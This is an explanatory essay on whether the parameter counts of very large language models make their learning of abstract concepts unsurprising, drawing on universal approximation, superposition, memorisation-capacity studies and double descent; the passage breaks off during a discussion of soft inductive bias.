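# Does the number of parameters in very large models make learning abstract concepts unsurprising?

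## The argument from model size and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network, which is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. It computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion of them, and some models of 2026 have about a trillion. Such models complete analogies, do arithmetic and continue unfamiliar patterns, all of which seem to require abstract concepts. A common response is that this is unsurprising, because a network with so many parameters has room for almost any concept. The dispute over how much that response explains is largely about the difference between what a network of a given size could compute and what training makes it compute.

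### Parameters and how training sets them

A unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum, usually after applying a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero. With two inputs and this function, it computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where w₁, w₂ and b are its three parameters. A language model has a great many such units, as well as components that move information between positions in the text and have parameters of the same kind. The parameters start as random values.

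Training then changes the parameters. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe this process as a loop. The model makes predictions on training samples, a loss function scores the predictions, and a learning algorithm uses the score to update the parameters. The loop repeats until some stopping point. For language, the correct answer is the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data. Tokens may be words, parts of words or single characters.

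Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the fragment "I like my coffee with cream and". A good model gives a high probability to "sugar". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, a quantity that goes by the name of surprisal. If "sugar" had a probability of 1/2, its surprisal is 1 bit; if it had 1/32, 5 bits. Over a text of T tokens the average loss is

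L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log₂ p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for all the parameters together and xₜ for the token at position t. The learning algorithm works out, for each parameter, how L would change if that one number rose a little, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η sets the length of the step. This method is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent when each step uses a random sample of the text.

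The loss L has no term for rules or concepts. Two parameter settings that give the same probabilities to the training tokens have the same loss, even if one of them computes a general rule and the other stores the answers one by one. To tell such settings apart, developers have to test the model on text they kept out of training.

"Parameter count" became ambiguous once developers began to build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Mistral Large 4, an open model from the French company Mistral, was released as a preview on 6 October 2026. The developer's documentation, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, gives 1.05 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model is a "mixture of experts" with 128 specialised subnetworks, and each step uses only four of them, plus one that every step shares. News.at also reports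 that the model card puts the active count slightly higher, at about 52 billion. So roughly one parameter in twenty is used for a given token. People who speak of "room" for concepts mostly mean the total, which limits what the model can store. The active count limits how much of what is stored can be used for any single prediction.

### What counts as an abstract concept

An abstract concept, in the sense that matters here, is a category, relation or rule that holds across instances with different surface forms. A model has learned it when it applies it to new instances. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives a small and very clear case, a prompt of three lines:

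brink, brank -> brunk
spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy
crick, crack ->

The first two lines have the form XiY, XaY -> XuY. In the first, X is "br" and Y is "nk"; in the second, X is "spl" and Y is "ffy". The same pattern gives "cruck" for the third line. The rule holds for any X and Y, regardless of what the strings mean, and "spluffy" is not an English word.

This example involves two abstractions. The parameters no longer change once training ends, so the model has to get the vowel rule from the two complete lines in the prompt. Training must have supplied something more general, a mechanism that picks up whatever pattern a series of lines has in common and continues it. Shanahan's explanation is that published text contains many such series, each with its own pattern, so completing the pattern is often the best prediction of the next token. The next few paragraphs treat the vowel rule as something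 a model has to learn from its training text, because the rule is easier to reason about than the general mechanism.

### The argument and its missing premise

Spelled out, the size argument goes roughly like this:

1. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters can represent almost any function: some setting of the parameters computes it. (Mathematicians have proved versions of this under the name of universal approximation.)
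2. An abstract concept is a function. The vowel rule takes the pair XiY, XaY and returns XuY.
3. So, for almost any abstract concept, some setting of the parameters computes it.
4. So it is no surprise when a model of this size learns one.

Even if the first three steps are true, step 4 does not follow from step 3, because it replaces "representable" with "learnable". A function is representable if some setting of the parameters computes it, and learnable if training on the given data finds such a setting.

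A function can fit the training text perfectly without being the vowel rule. Suppose the text contains a thousand different lines of Shanahan's kind, all with two letters before the vowel and two after it. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible cases, so the text leaves out 455,976 of them. Any function that gets the thousand lines right fits the text perfectly, whatever it returns for the rest. The vowel rule is one such function. Another is a table that holds the thousand answers and returns "zzzzz" for everything else. If none of the thousand lines has an "a" among those four letters, the rule "turn every *a* in the second word into *u*" also fits. Given "clima, clama", however, it returns "clumu", while the vowel rule returns "cluma".

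Size doesn't help to choose among these. A complete table of five-letter answers for all 456,976 cases takes about 10.7 million bits, so 11 million parameters could hold any such table even if each parameter held only one bit. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters has room for the vowel rule, but also for any one of these tables, however absurd. If having room for a function made learning it unsurprising, learning "zzzzz" would be just as unsurprising as learning the vowel rule.

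The argument needs a further premise between steps 3 and 4, that training always, or at least often, selects the abstract function from all those that fit the training data. The conclusion would then follow, but this premise is about training, and nothing in steps 1 to 3 supports it.

The same point in terms of probability:

P(learned) = P(representable) × P(learned given representable)

The equation holds because a model cannot learn a function that no setting of its parameters computes. One can read the probabilities as the degrees of belief of someone who knows a model's size but has not yet tested it. Greater size raises the first factor. In most designs, a larger network can reproduce a smaller one exactly, with the extra parameters set to zero or otherwise made idle, so it can represent everything the smaller one can and usually more. Once this factor is near 1, however, raising it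 further has little effect, since going from 0.99 to 1 raises the product by about one percent.

No comparable proof exists for the second factor. Extra parameters add both settings that compute the rule and settings that store tables. Researchers have to find out by experiment which of these gradient descent reaches, and in principle the second factor could rise with size, stay flat or fall.

### Positions on what size explains

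The published positions closest to the size argument nearly all add something to it. Shanahan describes a line of argument that he calls tempting. Neural networks can approximate any computable function, so with enough parameters, data and computing power, perhaps gradient descent will discover mechanisms that deserve words like "knowledge" and "belief", if such mechanisms are the best way to predict text. The "perhaps" and the "if" mark the premise missing from the size argument, that such mechanisms predict text best and that training will find them. Shanahan resists the conclusion for a different reason. He argues that a bare language model has no access to an external reality against which to check its words, so talk of belief in the full sense is out of place whatever mechanisms the model contains. That may be right about belief, but the objection doesn't apply to the vowel rule, because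 applying the rule requires no contact with the world.

Shanahan finds it plausible that a language model can acquire a pattern completion mechanism "with a degree of generality" if it has enough parameters, the dataset is sufficiently large, and the data has the right statistical properties. Only the first of these conditions concerns the size of the model. He adds that even when all three hold, there is no guarantee that the completions will respect logic.

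The best-known case for expecting abstraction from scale (parameters, training data and computation) is the scaling hypothesis. Gwern's essay on GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gives the strong version: once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern also gives a reason to believe the premise missing from the argument from size alone, which is that a big network contains a vast number of small sub-models, and averaging over them favours simple solutions. Memorised fragments do well early in training because they are quick to learn. In the space that a general method of addition would need, a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums, enough to cover all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. But there are a million sums of two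 numbers below 1,000, and text from the internet contains much longer numbers. A table of all these sums would be far too large, so after enough examples addition itself becomes the simplest way to predict them.

This is a conjecture, as Gwern acknowledges, and it depends on data at least as much as on size. In one respect, greater size favours memorising, because the table's disadvantage is the room it takes up and a bigger network has more room. In the slides *Intuitions on Language Models*, Wei (2024), then a researcher at OpenAI, says it is hard to explain why scaling works and offers a guess based on this fact: a small model has few parameters available for memorising, whereas a large one has enough to keep rare facts. This is persuasive as an account of stored facts, but on its own it implies less pressure to learn general rules. Gwern's conjecture therefore needs the training data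 to grow along with the network, and the essay includes that condition, since it holds that larger is better if there is enough data and computation to get past the easy solutions.

It is hard to attribute a particular model's abilities, or lack of them, to its size. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, but by Gwern's account its predecessor GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, could not. Gwern writes that perhaps GPT-2 was too small or too shallow, or perhaps its developers had not trained it for long enough on enough data, an explanation that doesn't involve the number of parameters.

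A narrower argument concerns abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, an essay on John D. Cook's blog, gives what its author calls a plausibility argument that such jumps should not be surprising. It treats the parameter count as a budget of bits that training has to divide among many tasks. A circuit of logic gates that adds 1 to any eight-bit number needs some minimum number of gates, K, and no circuit with K − 1 gates can do it. A circuit for seven-bit numbers needs only slightly fewer gates but handles half as many numbers, 128 instead of 256. Similarly, as models grow, the part of the budget available for a task will at some point be enough for a fully accurate algorithm, and the ability will seem to appear suddenly.

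This is quite a good account of the first factor. But the author concedes that training does not seem to find the best circuits for arithmetic, the essay's main example, even though the model can represent the exact circuit. Training instead produces a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules that get many sums right but would have to grow without limit to cover numbers of every length.

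Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two scaling hypotheses. The weak one, which researchers have measured best, is that the loss on unseen data falls as a power law of the computation spent on training. The strong one is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. (Gwern uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for a different view, which the essay ascribes to DeepMind in 2020, that researchers must find the right algorithms module by module before scaling them.) The power law has the form L = aCᵏ, where L is the loss, C is the computation, and a and k are constants. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite early measurements that put k between −0.07 and −0.35, depending on the task. At those values, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by between 0.85 and 0.45.

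A scaling law for loss has no term for any particular concept, and learning a single concept can barely change the loss. Gwern estimates that a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" would have a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that chooses at random. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with very different accounts of which concepts a model has learned at which size.

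According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, critics of scaling hold that cognitive ability depends more on the design of the algorithm than on brute-force learning, and that flawed tests have exaggerated the breakthroughs. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) associate intelligence with using abilities to solve problems increasingly efficiently and quickly, under the slogan "less is more". On that definition, a trillion parameters are no sign of intelligence, and are arguably slight evidence against it if a much smaller system could do the same work.

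Defenders of scaling can cite the history of AI. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods with more computation eventually outperformed methods that relied on human knowledge of the task. Similarly, the basic algorithms of deep learning existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, with bigger datasets and better hardware. This history is evidence against the view that clever design matters most. It is weaker evidence for the importance of parameter count in particular, because data and computation grew at the same time, and because people still had to choose the learning and search methods that succeeded.

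### Three senses of "surprising"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "surprising", which can mean *contrary to earlier forecasts*. In that sense GPT-3 was surprising, at least to Gwern, who had expected the benefits of scale to start tapering off by about 100 billion parameters and knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that its abilities would appear where they did. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have foreseen it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that a hypothesis with unpredictability built into it cannot fail a test, and they ask proponents to name the abilities in advance. The size argument has trouble meeting that demand too, because "almost any concept" doesn't name one. Surprise of this kind also depends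 on who was forecasting and when, and it fades as forecasters adjust.

"Surprising" can also mean *improbable given what we know*. Surprisal, the quantity in the training loss, measures exactly this, and taking logarithms turns the earlier product into a sum:

−log₂ P(learned) = −log₂ P(representable) − log₂ P(learned given representable)

Suppose an observer thinks it an even chance that a model can represent some concept, and puts the chance that training finds it, if so, at 1 in 1,024. Learning that the model has the concept then carries 1 + 10 = 11 bits of surprise. News that the model has a trillion parameters can remove the first bit, by settling that the concept is representable. The other ten remain unless the observer also has grounds for thinking that training favours such concepts, or that larger size makes it favour them more. (The numbers are invented, of course. Someone who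 already expects training to find general rules will start with a much smaller second term, and for that person the size argument may well seem to finish the job.)

Finally, "surprising" can mean *unexplained*. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, uses the phrase "creation without understanding" to describe how people build systems whose large-scale behaviour they cannot derive analytically. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, connects this with the older idea of emergence in complex systems, where looking at the parts is not enough to explain the whole. It distinguishes the older idea from the newer definition now common for language models. Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, also calls it an open question why these models work so well.

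A result can be probable and still unexplained. Someone who has watched twenty large models complete Shanahan's pattern will confidently expect the twenty-first to complete it too, but may have no idea why. An explanation would have to show why gradient descent arrives at a general rule when so many lookup tables would have fitted the training text equally well. The number of parameters can't explain this, because it would be the same in either case.

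## What hundreds of billions of parameters can represent and store

The size argument starts from the claim that a very large network can represent almost any function. People usually base this claim on the universal approximation theorem, which is general and well established but does not fully support it. Researchers have since quantified two more specific measures of capacity, the number of features that fit into a model's internal activity and the number of bits its parameters store.

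### What the universal approximation theorem proves

*Meta-Learning and Universality* (2017) traces the theorem to three papers of 1989, by Cybenko, by Funahashi, and by Hornik and colleagues. It concerns networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0. Then, for some number of units, there are weights A, b and C such that the network

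g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

differs from f(x) by less than ε at every point x in K. Here σ is the simple function that each unit applies to its sum. Any continuous σ will do if it isn't a polynomial, so max(0, ·) qualifies.

A network with a single input shows why this works. The unit max(0, x − t) outputs zero up to t and then rises in a straight line, so adding it to a network bends the network's graph at t. With enough bends, the graph can closely follow any curve. Ten units can approximate x² between 0 and 1 with ten straight segments and a largest error of 0.0025. A hundred units reduce the error to 0.000025.

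But the ten-unit network amounts to a table of the values of x² at eleven points, joined by straight lines. The theorem guarantees nothing outside the region K, and at x = 2 this network outputs 2.9 instead of 4. This matters because many abstract concepts have no natural boundary. The rule for adding numbers applies to numbers of any length, but an approximation of addition on numbers below 1,000 may be useless for larger numbers.

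The theorem also doesn't show how to find the weights. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which argues against the view that large networks will amount to general intelligence, grants that the networks are not limited by what they can represent. It objects that the theorem leaves open whether gradient-based training on finite data will ever find the right weights.

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that some number of units is enough, but it sets no limit on that number. Universality is therefore a property of the whole family of such networks, of all sizes, and not of any single network. *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) extends the result to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and shows that one layer is enough under suitable conditions. This doesn't show that models the size of GPT-3 or larger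 have any special ability.

GPT-3 cannot represent most functions, even of very short inputs. If each of its 175 billion parameters takes 16 bits, the model has 2^(2.8 trillion) possible settings, and each setting computes one function. There are 2^42, or about 4.4 trillion, strings of 42 binary digits. A yes/no function can assign either answer to each string independently, so there are 2^(4.4 trillion) such functions, and GPT-3 can represent at most one in 2^(1.6 trillion) of them. These inputs are shorter than three tokens of text, which take about 47 binary digits with a vocabulary of 50,000.

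So the first step of the size argument is false if "almost any function" means most functions. Its defenders can reply that nearly all of those functions are patternless tables that nobody would call a concept, and that concepts people can define in a sentence are a tiny minority. The claim should then be that a large network can represent almost any function *with a short description*. This is much more plausible, but still not quite right. "The prime factors of this 1,000-digit number" is a short description, but nobody knows how to compute them with the amount of arithmetic a language model can do in one step.

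### Fitting many features into fewer dimensions

At each position in a text, a language model's state at a given layer is a list of d numbers, or a vector in d-dimensional space. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, gives d as 12,288 for GPT-3 and 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. If each feature needed its own dimension, GPT-3 could represent only 12,288 features at any one layer, which is fewer than the number of words an educated adult knows.

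Superposition removes this limit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature i as a direction wᵢ of length 1. When several features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the state is the sum x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … . A later layer reads off feature j by multiplying x with wⱼ, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results:

wⱼ · x = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

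The first term is the strength the layer needs. The second is noise from the other features, and its size depends on the overlaps wᵢ · wⱼ, which are the cosines of the angles between the directions. The overlap is zero at right angles, but only d directions can all be at right angles. A model can use many more than d directions if small overlaps are allowed.

The smallest instructive case in the paper has five features in two dimensions. When the features are usually all present, the trained network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 90 percent of the time, the network represents all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so if only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the five readings going around the pentagon are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A unit with max(0, ·) can subtract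 0.31 and replace negative values with zero, which leaves only feature 1.

The trick fails when features 1 and 3 are present together. Each then reads 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent most of the time. Language probably meets that condition quite well, since a given sentence is unrelated to most of the things one could write about. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), common or important features tend to get cleaner directions of their own, while rare ones can be packed closely with less harm.

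How many directions fit? Elhage and colleagues point out that the number grows exponentially with d. A lemma in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) makes this concrete. If one draws N directions at random in d dimensions, the probability that any pair has an overlap larger than ν, in either sign, is at most

N² √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ν²/2)

As long as this is below 1, some set of N directions with no such pair must exist. Solving for N gives

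N ≈ 1.26 · exp((d − 1)ν²/4)

With ν = 0.1, all angles are between about 84 and 96 degrees. The formula then gives about 28 trillion directions for d = 12,288, but only about 35,000 for d = 4,096. For d = 1,024 it gives 16, even though 1,024 directions fit there at exact right angles. The formula only guarantees what random drawing can achieve, and careful placement fits far more directions in lower dimensions. Luisto's computer searches found 8,000 directions in 1,024 dimensions with no overlap above 0.071.

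In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) tries to estimate how many directions actual models can hold. Guha measures the overlaps between the directions a model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary, and treats the upper edge of the main cluster as the maximum allowable overlap. For Llama 2 7B this is 0.0645. A standard bound for random directions then gives about 8 directions, although the vocabulary alone has 32,000 tokens. Guha therefore used a computer to arrange up to 32,000 directions with as little overlap as it could, fitted a formula to the results, and estimated about 40 million directions for this model.

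The figure is very uncertain. Guha fitted two versions of the formula, and for the same model the simpler one gives about 2 billion. The estimate is also very sensitive to the tolerated overlap. At d = 8,192, raising the overlap from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. The overlap results from training, so the model's dimensions alone don't determine how many directions fit. Guha found that the larger models in the sample tended to have smaller overlaps, rather than using their extra dimensions to fit as many directions as possible. He also warns that the number of directions that can exist can't be used to infer how many a model has learned to use.

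Another reason not to read these numbers as counts of available concepts is that a direction is useful only if the model has parameters that detect the feature and write it into the state. A detector for one direction in 4,096 dimensions takes 4,096 weights, so 40 million separate detectors would take 164 billion. Llama 2 7B has about 7 billion parameters. A model can save weights by building some features out of others, but it still seems to run out of parameters well before it runs out of directions, so the next question is how much the parameters can store.

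### How many bits a parameter stores

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this with data that has no pattern at all. They generated sequences of 64 tokens and drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so that each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each sequence 704. No rule helps to predict such a sequence, and a model that has never seen it cannot get its average surprisal below 11 bits per token. If the surprisal is lower after training, the model must have stored something about that sequence in its parameters. For N sequences,

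bits memorised = 704 · N − (total surprisal of the N sequences after training)

The researchers trained small GPT-style models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on datasets of increasing size. Each model memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.86 million parameters reached its limit at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 of these sequences.

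At 16-bit precision, the plateau was about 3.6 bits per parameter across most sizes, although individual designs ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment at 32-bit precision, the average rose only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the additional bits weren't used for storage. They describe the estimate as a lower bound, because gradient descent may miss settings that would store more. The estimate is therefore closer to what a model can learn than to what it can represent, which makes it more relevant to trained models than the 1989 theorem.

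An earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, is lower, at 2 bits per parameter. They invented up to 20 million people and trained models on their biographies, which gave each person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They generated nearly all of these details independently, so the amount of information can be calculated exactly. It is about 47 bits per person, including 16 for the date of birth. At 2 bits per parameter, a model uses roughly 23 parameters to store each person's details.

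The two results differ mainly in what counts as stored. Morris and colleagues count any reduction in surprisal on an exact sequence. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording and order of the sentences, so a model had to associate a fact with a name across many phrasings. The models could then answer questions such as when a person was born. This form of storage is more useful, and it plausibly takes more parameters per bit.

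The amount of repetition differed as well. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits when each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, and only 1 bit with 100 occurrences. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step, which means that a dataset of 36,000 sequences went through training more than 50,000 times. (They attribute the lower estimate to quantization, i.e. rounding parameters to fewer bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li obtained it from ordinary 16-bit training, and rounding to 8 bits afterwards left it unchanged. Rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7.)

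*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two figures as a range, 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together. The 2-bit figure assumes clean data. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact occurred 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When a special token marked the start of useful text, they stored half as much. So models of the same size can store very different amounts, depending on how often useful text occurs and how easily they can recognise it.

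A model can only memorise random strings, because they contain no general patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with text from the web, where general patterns help. To separate memorisation from generalisation, they compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text, and counted as memorised only what the smaller model predicted better than the reference. As the amount of text grew, memorisation first rose, as it had with random strings, and then fell. Performance on unseen text got worse as the dataset's size in bits approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded that capacity.

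The turning point came at a larger dataset for a larger model. One theory, from Morris and colleagues, is that a model that can no longer store examples one by one has to share information between them to save capacity, and that this sharing is generalisation. The experiment doesn't show the sharing directly. More text also contains more evidence of its patterns, which would help a model of any size. But this alone doesn't explain why the turning point should move with the parameter count, so I think lack of capacity is probably at least part of the cause. "Generalisation" here means lower loss on unseen text, which can come from learning common phrases as well as abstract concepts.

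### A table of sums and the rule behind it

The difference between learning a rule and memorizing a table of answers is clearer in addition modulo 113 than in language. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and 113 is subtracted from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, and each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to store, so a full table takes about 87,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 24,000 parameters can hold it.

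The rule is far shorter. In the programming language Python it is (a+b)%113, nine characters or 72 bits. A network can't run Python, but if it receives a and b as numbers, it can compute

a + b − 113 · max(0, a + b − 112) + 113 · max(0, a + b − 113)

If the sum is at most 112, both maxima are zero. If it is larger, the first maximum exceeds the second by exactly 1, and the expression subtracts 113. Computing the expression takes three units and 13 parameters. A language model takes in and outputs tokens, and converting between tokens and numbers would add a few hundred parameters.

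A network with 30,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, thus has room for both the rule and the table, and GPT-3 has room for seven million copies of the table. Lack of room can force a network to use the rule only if it has between a few hundred parameters, enough for the rule, and about 24,000, enough for the table. If the network is trained on only 30 percent of the sums, the upper limit falls to about 7,300 parameters, which is enough to store those 3,831 answers. This smaller table doesn't help with the other 8,938 sums, but the training loss doesn't include them.

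As with the vowel rule, having room for both the table and the rule doesn't determine which one a network learns. Small networks with plenty of space for the table sometimes learn to compute modular sums they never saw in training, using a method quite unlike the formula above. Something other than a shortage of parameters must therefore be able to favour the rule.

### Capacity compared with training data

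Unlike a network that learns modular addition, a language model trains on an enormous amount of text. A rough way to compare its storage capacity with that text is to multiply its parameter count by 3.6 bits and divide by the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, *LanguageModelsareFew ShotLearners*, a summary of the paper that introduced the model, gives 300 billion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, gives 15.6 trillion tokens for the 405-billion-parameter model and about 15 trillion for the series as a whole. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, at 400 billion total parameters and about 22 trillion tokens.

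| Model | Total parameters | Training tokens | Capacity per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.1 bits |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 0.09 bits |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | about 22 trillion | 0.07 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 0.002 bits |

For Maverick, the total parameter count is the right number to use, even though only 17 billion parameters are active for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model of the same total size, though it used just 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token.

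If we assume, for illustration, that a token of text still carries 3 bits of surprisal after a model has used all the general patterns it has learned, GPT-3 could store about 70 percent of the remaining information in its training text, and Llama 3.1 405B about 3 percent. The newer model has much less room relative to its training text because it has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on 52 times as many tokens.

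These figures are long extrapolations. The largest model in the random-string experiment had 20 million parameters, so Llama 3.1 405B is about 20,000 times larger. More importantly, the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from training on sequences repeated many thousands of times, whereas GPT-3 was trained on only part of some of its datasets and went through others a few times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored half as much knowledge after 100 repetitions as after 1,000, so a large model that is trained on most of its text only once or twice probably stores far less than 3.6 bits per parameter. The table's figures are therefore best read as upper limits, and for most of the text, too little repetition may limit memorisation before capacity does.

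If the training text stays fixed, adding parameters reduces the pressure to compress. As long as a model can't store everything that its patterns fail to predict, a better pattern lowers the training loss, because it predicts tokens that the model would otherwise have got wrong, or frees capacity for others. Under the 3-bit assumption, patterns leave about 47 trillion bits of Llama 3.1 405B's training text unpredicted, which would fill 13 trillion parameters. A larger model could store all of those bits if it saw the text often enough, and finding another general rule would then no longer lower its training loss. In this respect, a high parameter count is a reason to expect *less* abstraction. Morris and colleagues' results with web text offer limited support for this, since memorisation of individual sequences increased with the number of parameters and decreased with the amount of text.

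The extra capacity of larger models doesn't imply that they learn fewer general rules. Llama 3.1 8B has about one-fiftieth as much capacity per token as the 405B model, so it should have to compress its training data far more. Yet Meta's paper reports that the 8B model solved 51.9 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, while the 405B model solved 73.8 percent. Some of that difference may come from stored facts and methods, but a shortage of capacity can't explain the larger model's advantage.

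## Why a network that could memorise often learns a simpler rule

A network with room for both a rule and a table of answers may end up with either. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained an Inception network with 1.65 million parameters on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. When trained on the true labels, the network correctly classified all of the training images and 85.75 percent of new ones. The researchers then gave every training image a random label, so a ship might be labelled a cat, and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again matched all 50,000 labels, but it classified only 9.78 percent of new images correctly, about the rate of guessing among ten classes.

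With random labels there was no pattern to learn, so the network must have stored the labels one by one. It had ample room, since 50,000 random choices among ten classes amount to about 166,000 bits, which would fit into 46,000 parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. The two runs had the same parameter count, design and learning algorithm but differed in whether the labels had a pattern, so size can't explain why the network generalised in one run and memorised in the other.

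The network's design also matters. A plain fully connected network with 1.74 million parameters, slightly more than the Inception network, fitted all the true labels too, but got only 52 percent of new images right. Regularisation, which means adding measures against memorising, matters less than many researchers had assumed. With two such measures, a penalty on large weights and training on randomly cropped images, the Inception network got 89.05 percent of new images right, compared with 85.75 percent without either.

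When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted every label, and its accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. So a single network can learn a pattern from the correct labels and memorise the incorrect ones as exceptions.

Whatever steers networks towards general rules must be a preference, since it does not stop them from fitting data that has no pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains how the random labels count against a stricter limit. If gradient descent could reach only a small set of simple functions, however many the network can represent, the network would have failed to fit the random labels, but it fitted them perfectly.

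The experiment was awkward for the established theory of generalisation, which measures how flexible a whole family of functions is. Its best-known measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples to which the family can give every possible combination of two labels. If the VC dimension is d and there are n training examples, the theory limits the gap between training error and true error to roughly √(d ln n / n). For a network that can fit arbitrary labels on its whole training set, d is at least n, so the limit is above 1. That makes it useless, because two error rates can never differ by more than 1. The parameter count is also an unreliable guide to this kind of flexibility. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have only one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension. Any number of points can be placed so that, for every pattern of positive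 and negative values, some α produces it.

### Why test error can fall twice

In many kinds of models, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows, a pattern known as double descent. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit every training example. Statisticians had long expected the error to fall as a model became more flexible and then to rise as the model began to fit noise, but not to fall again.

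The simplest case is a set of linear equations with n data points and d adjustable coefficients. If d is smaller than n, the model usually can't fit all the points. If d equals n, exactly one setting fits them, and it may need huge positive and negative coefficients to reproduce the noise. Test error peaks here because the model has to fit every point and there is no alternative setting that does. If d is larger than n, infinitely many settings fit, and a training method that favours small coefficients can find a smoother one.

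Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the first descriptions of double descent back to at least 1989. The paper also reproduces it with a linear model, so it is not unique to large neural networks. Its causes may differ between settings, though. Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, proves that double descent occurs in networks trained with a particular penalty on their weights. Yu finds that test error rises in these networks because the penalty pushes them away from the correct function, not because they fit noise. Yu doesn't claim that this explains double descent in networks trained without such a penalty.

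Double descent, often cited as evidence that more parameters are better, depends in the linear case on how the learner chooses among the solutions that extra coefficients add. The extra coefficients help only because the learner's method of choosing is good, and with a bad method they would make its predictions worse.

### A flexible model with a preference for simple functions

Wilson attributes both double descent and the random-label results to what he calls a soft inductive bias. A learner with this bias can reach any function, but it favours some over others when they fit the data equally well. A hard bias would rule out the disfavoured functions altogether, as fitting data with only straight lines rules out curves.

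His main example is a polynomial of high order,

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J

which the learner fits by minimising

(misfit to the data) + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1.

The second term penalises higher-order coefficients more heavily. In one of Wilson's demonstrations, J is 150 and γ is 2.

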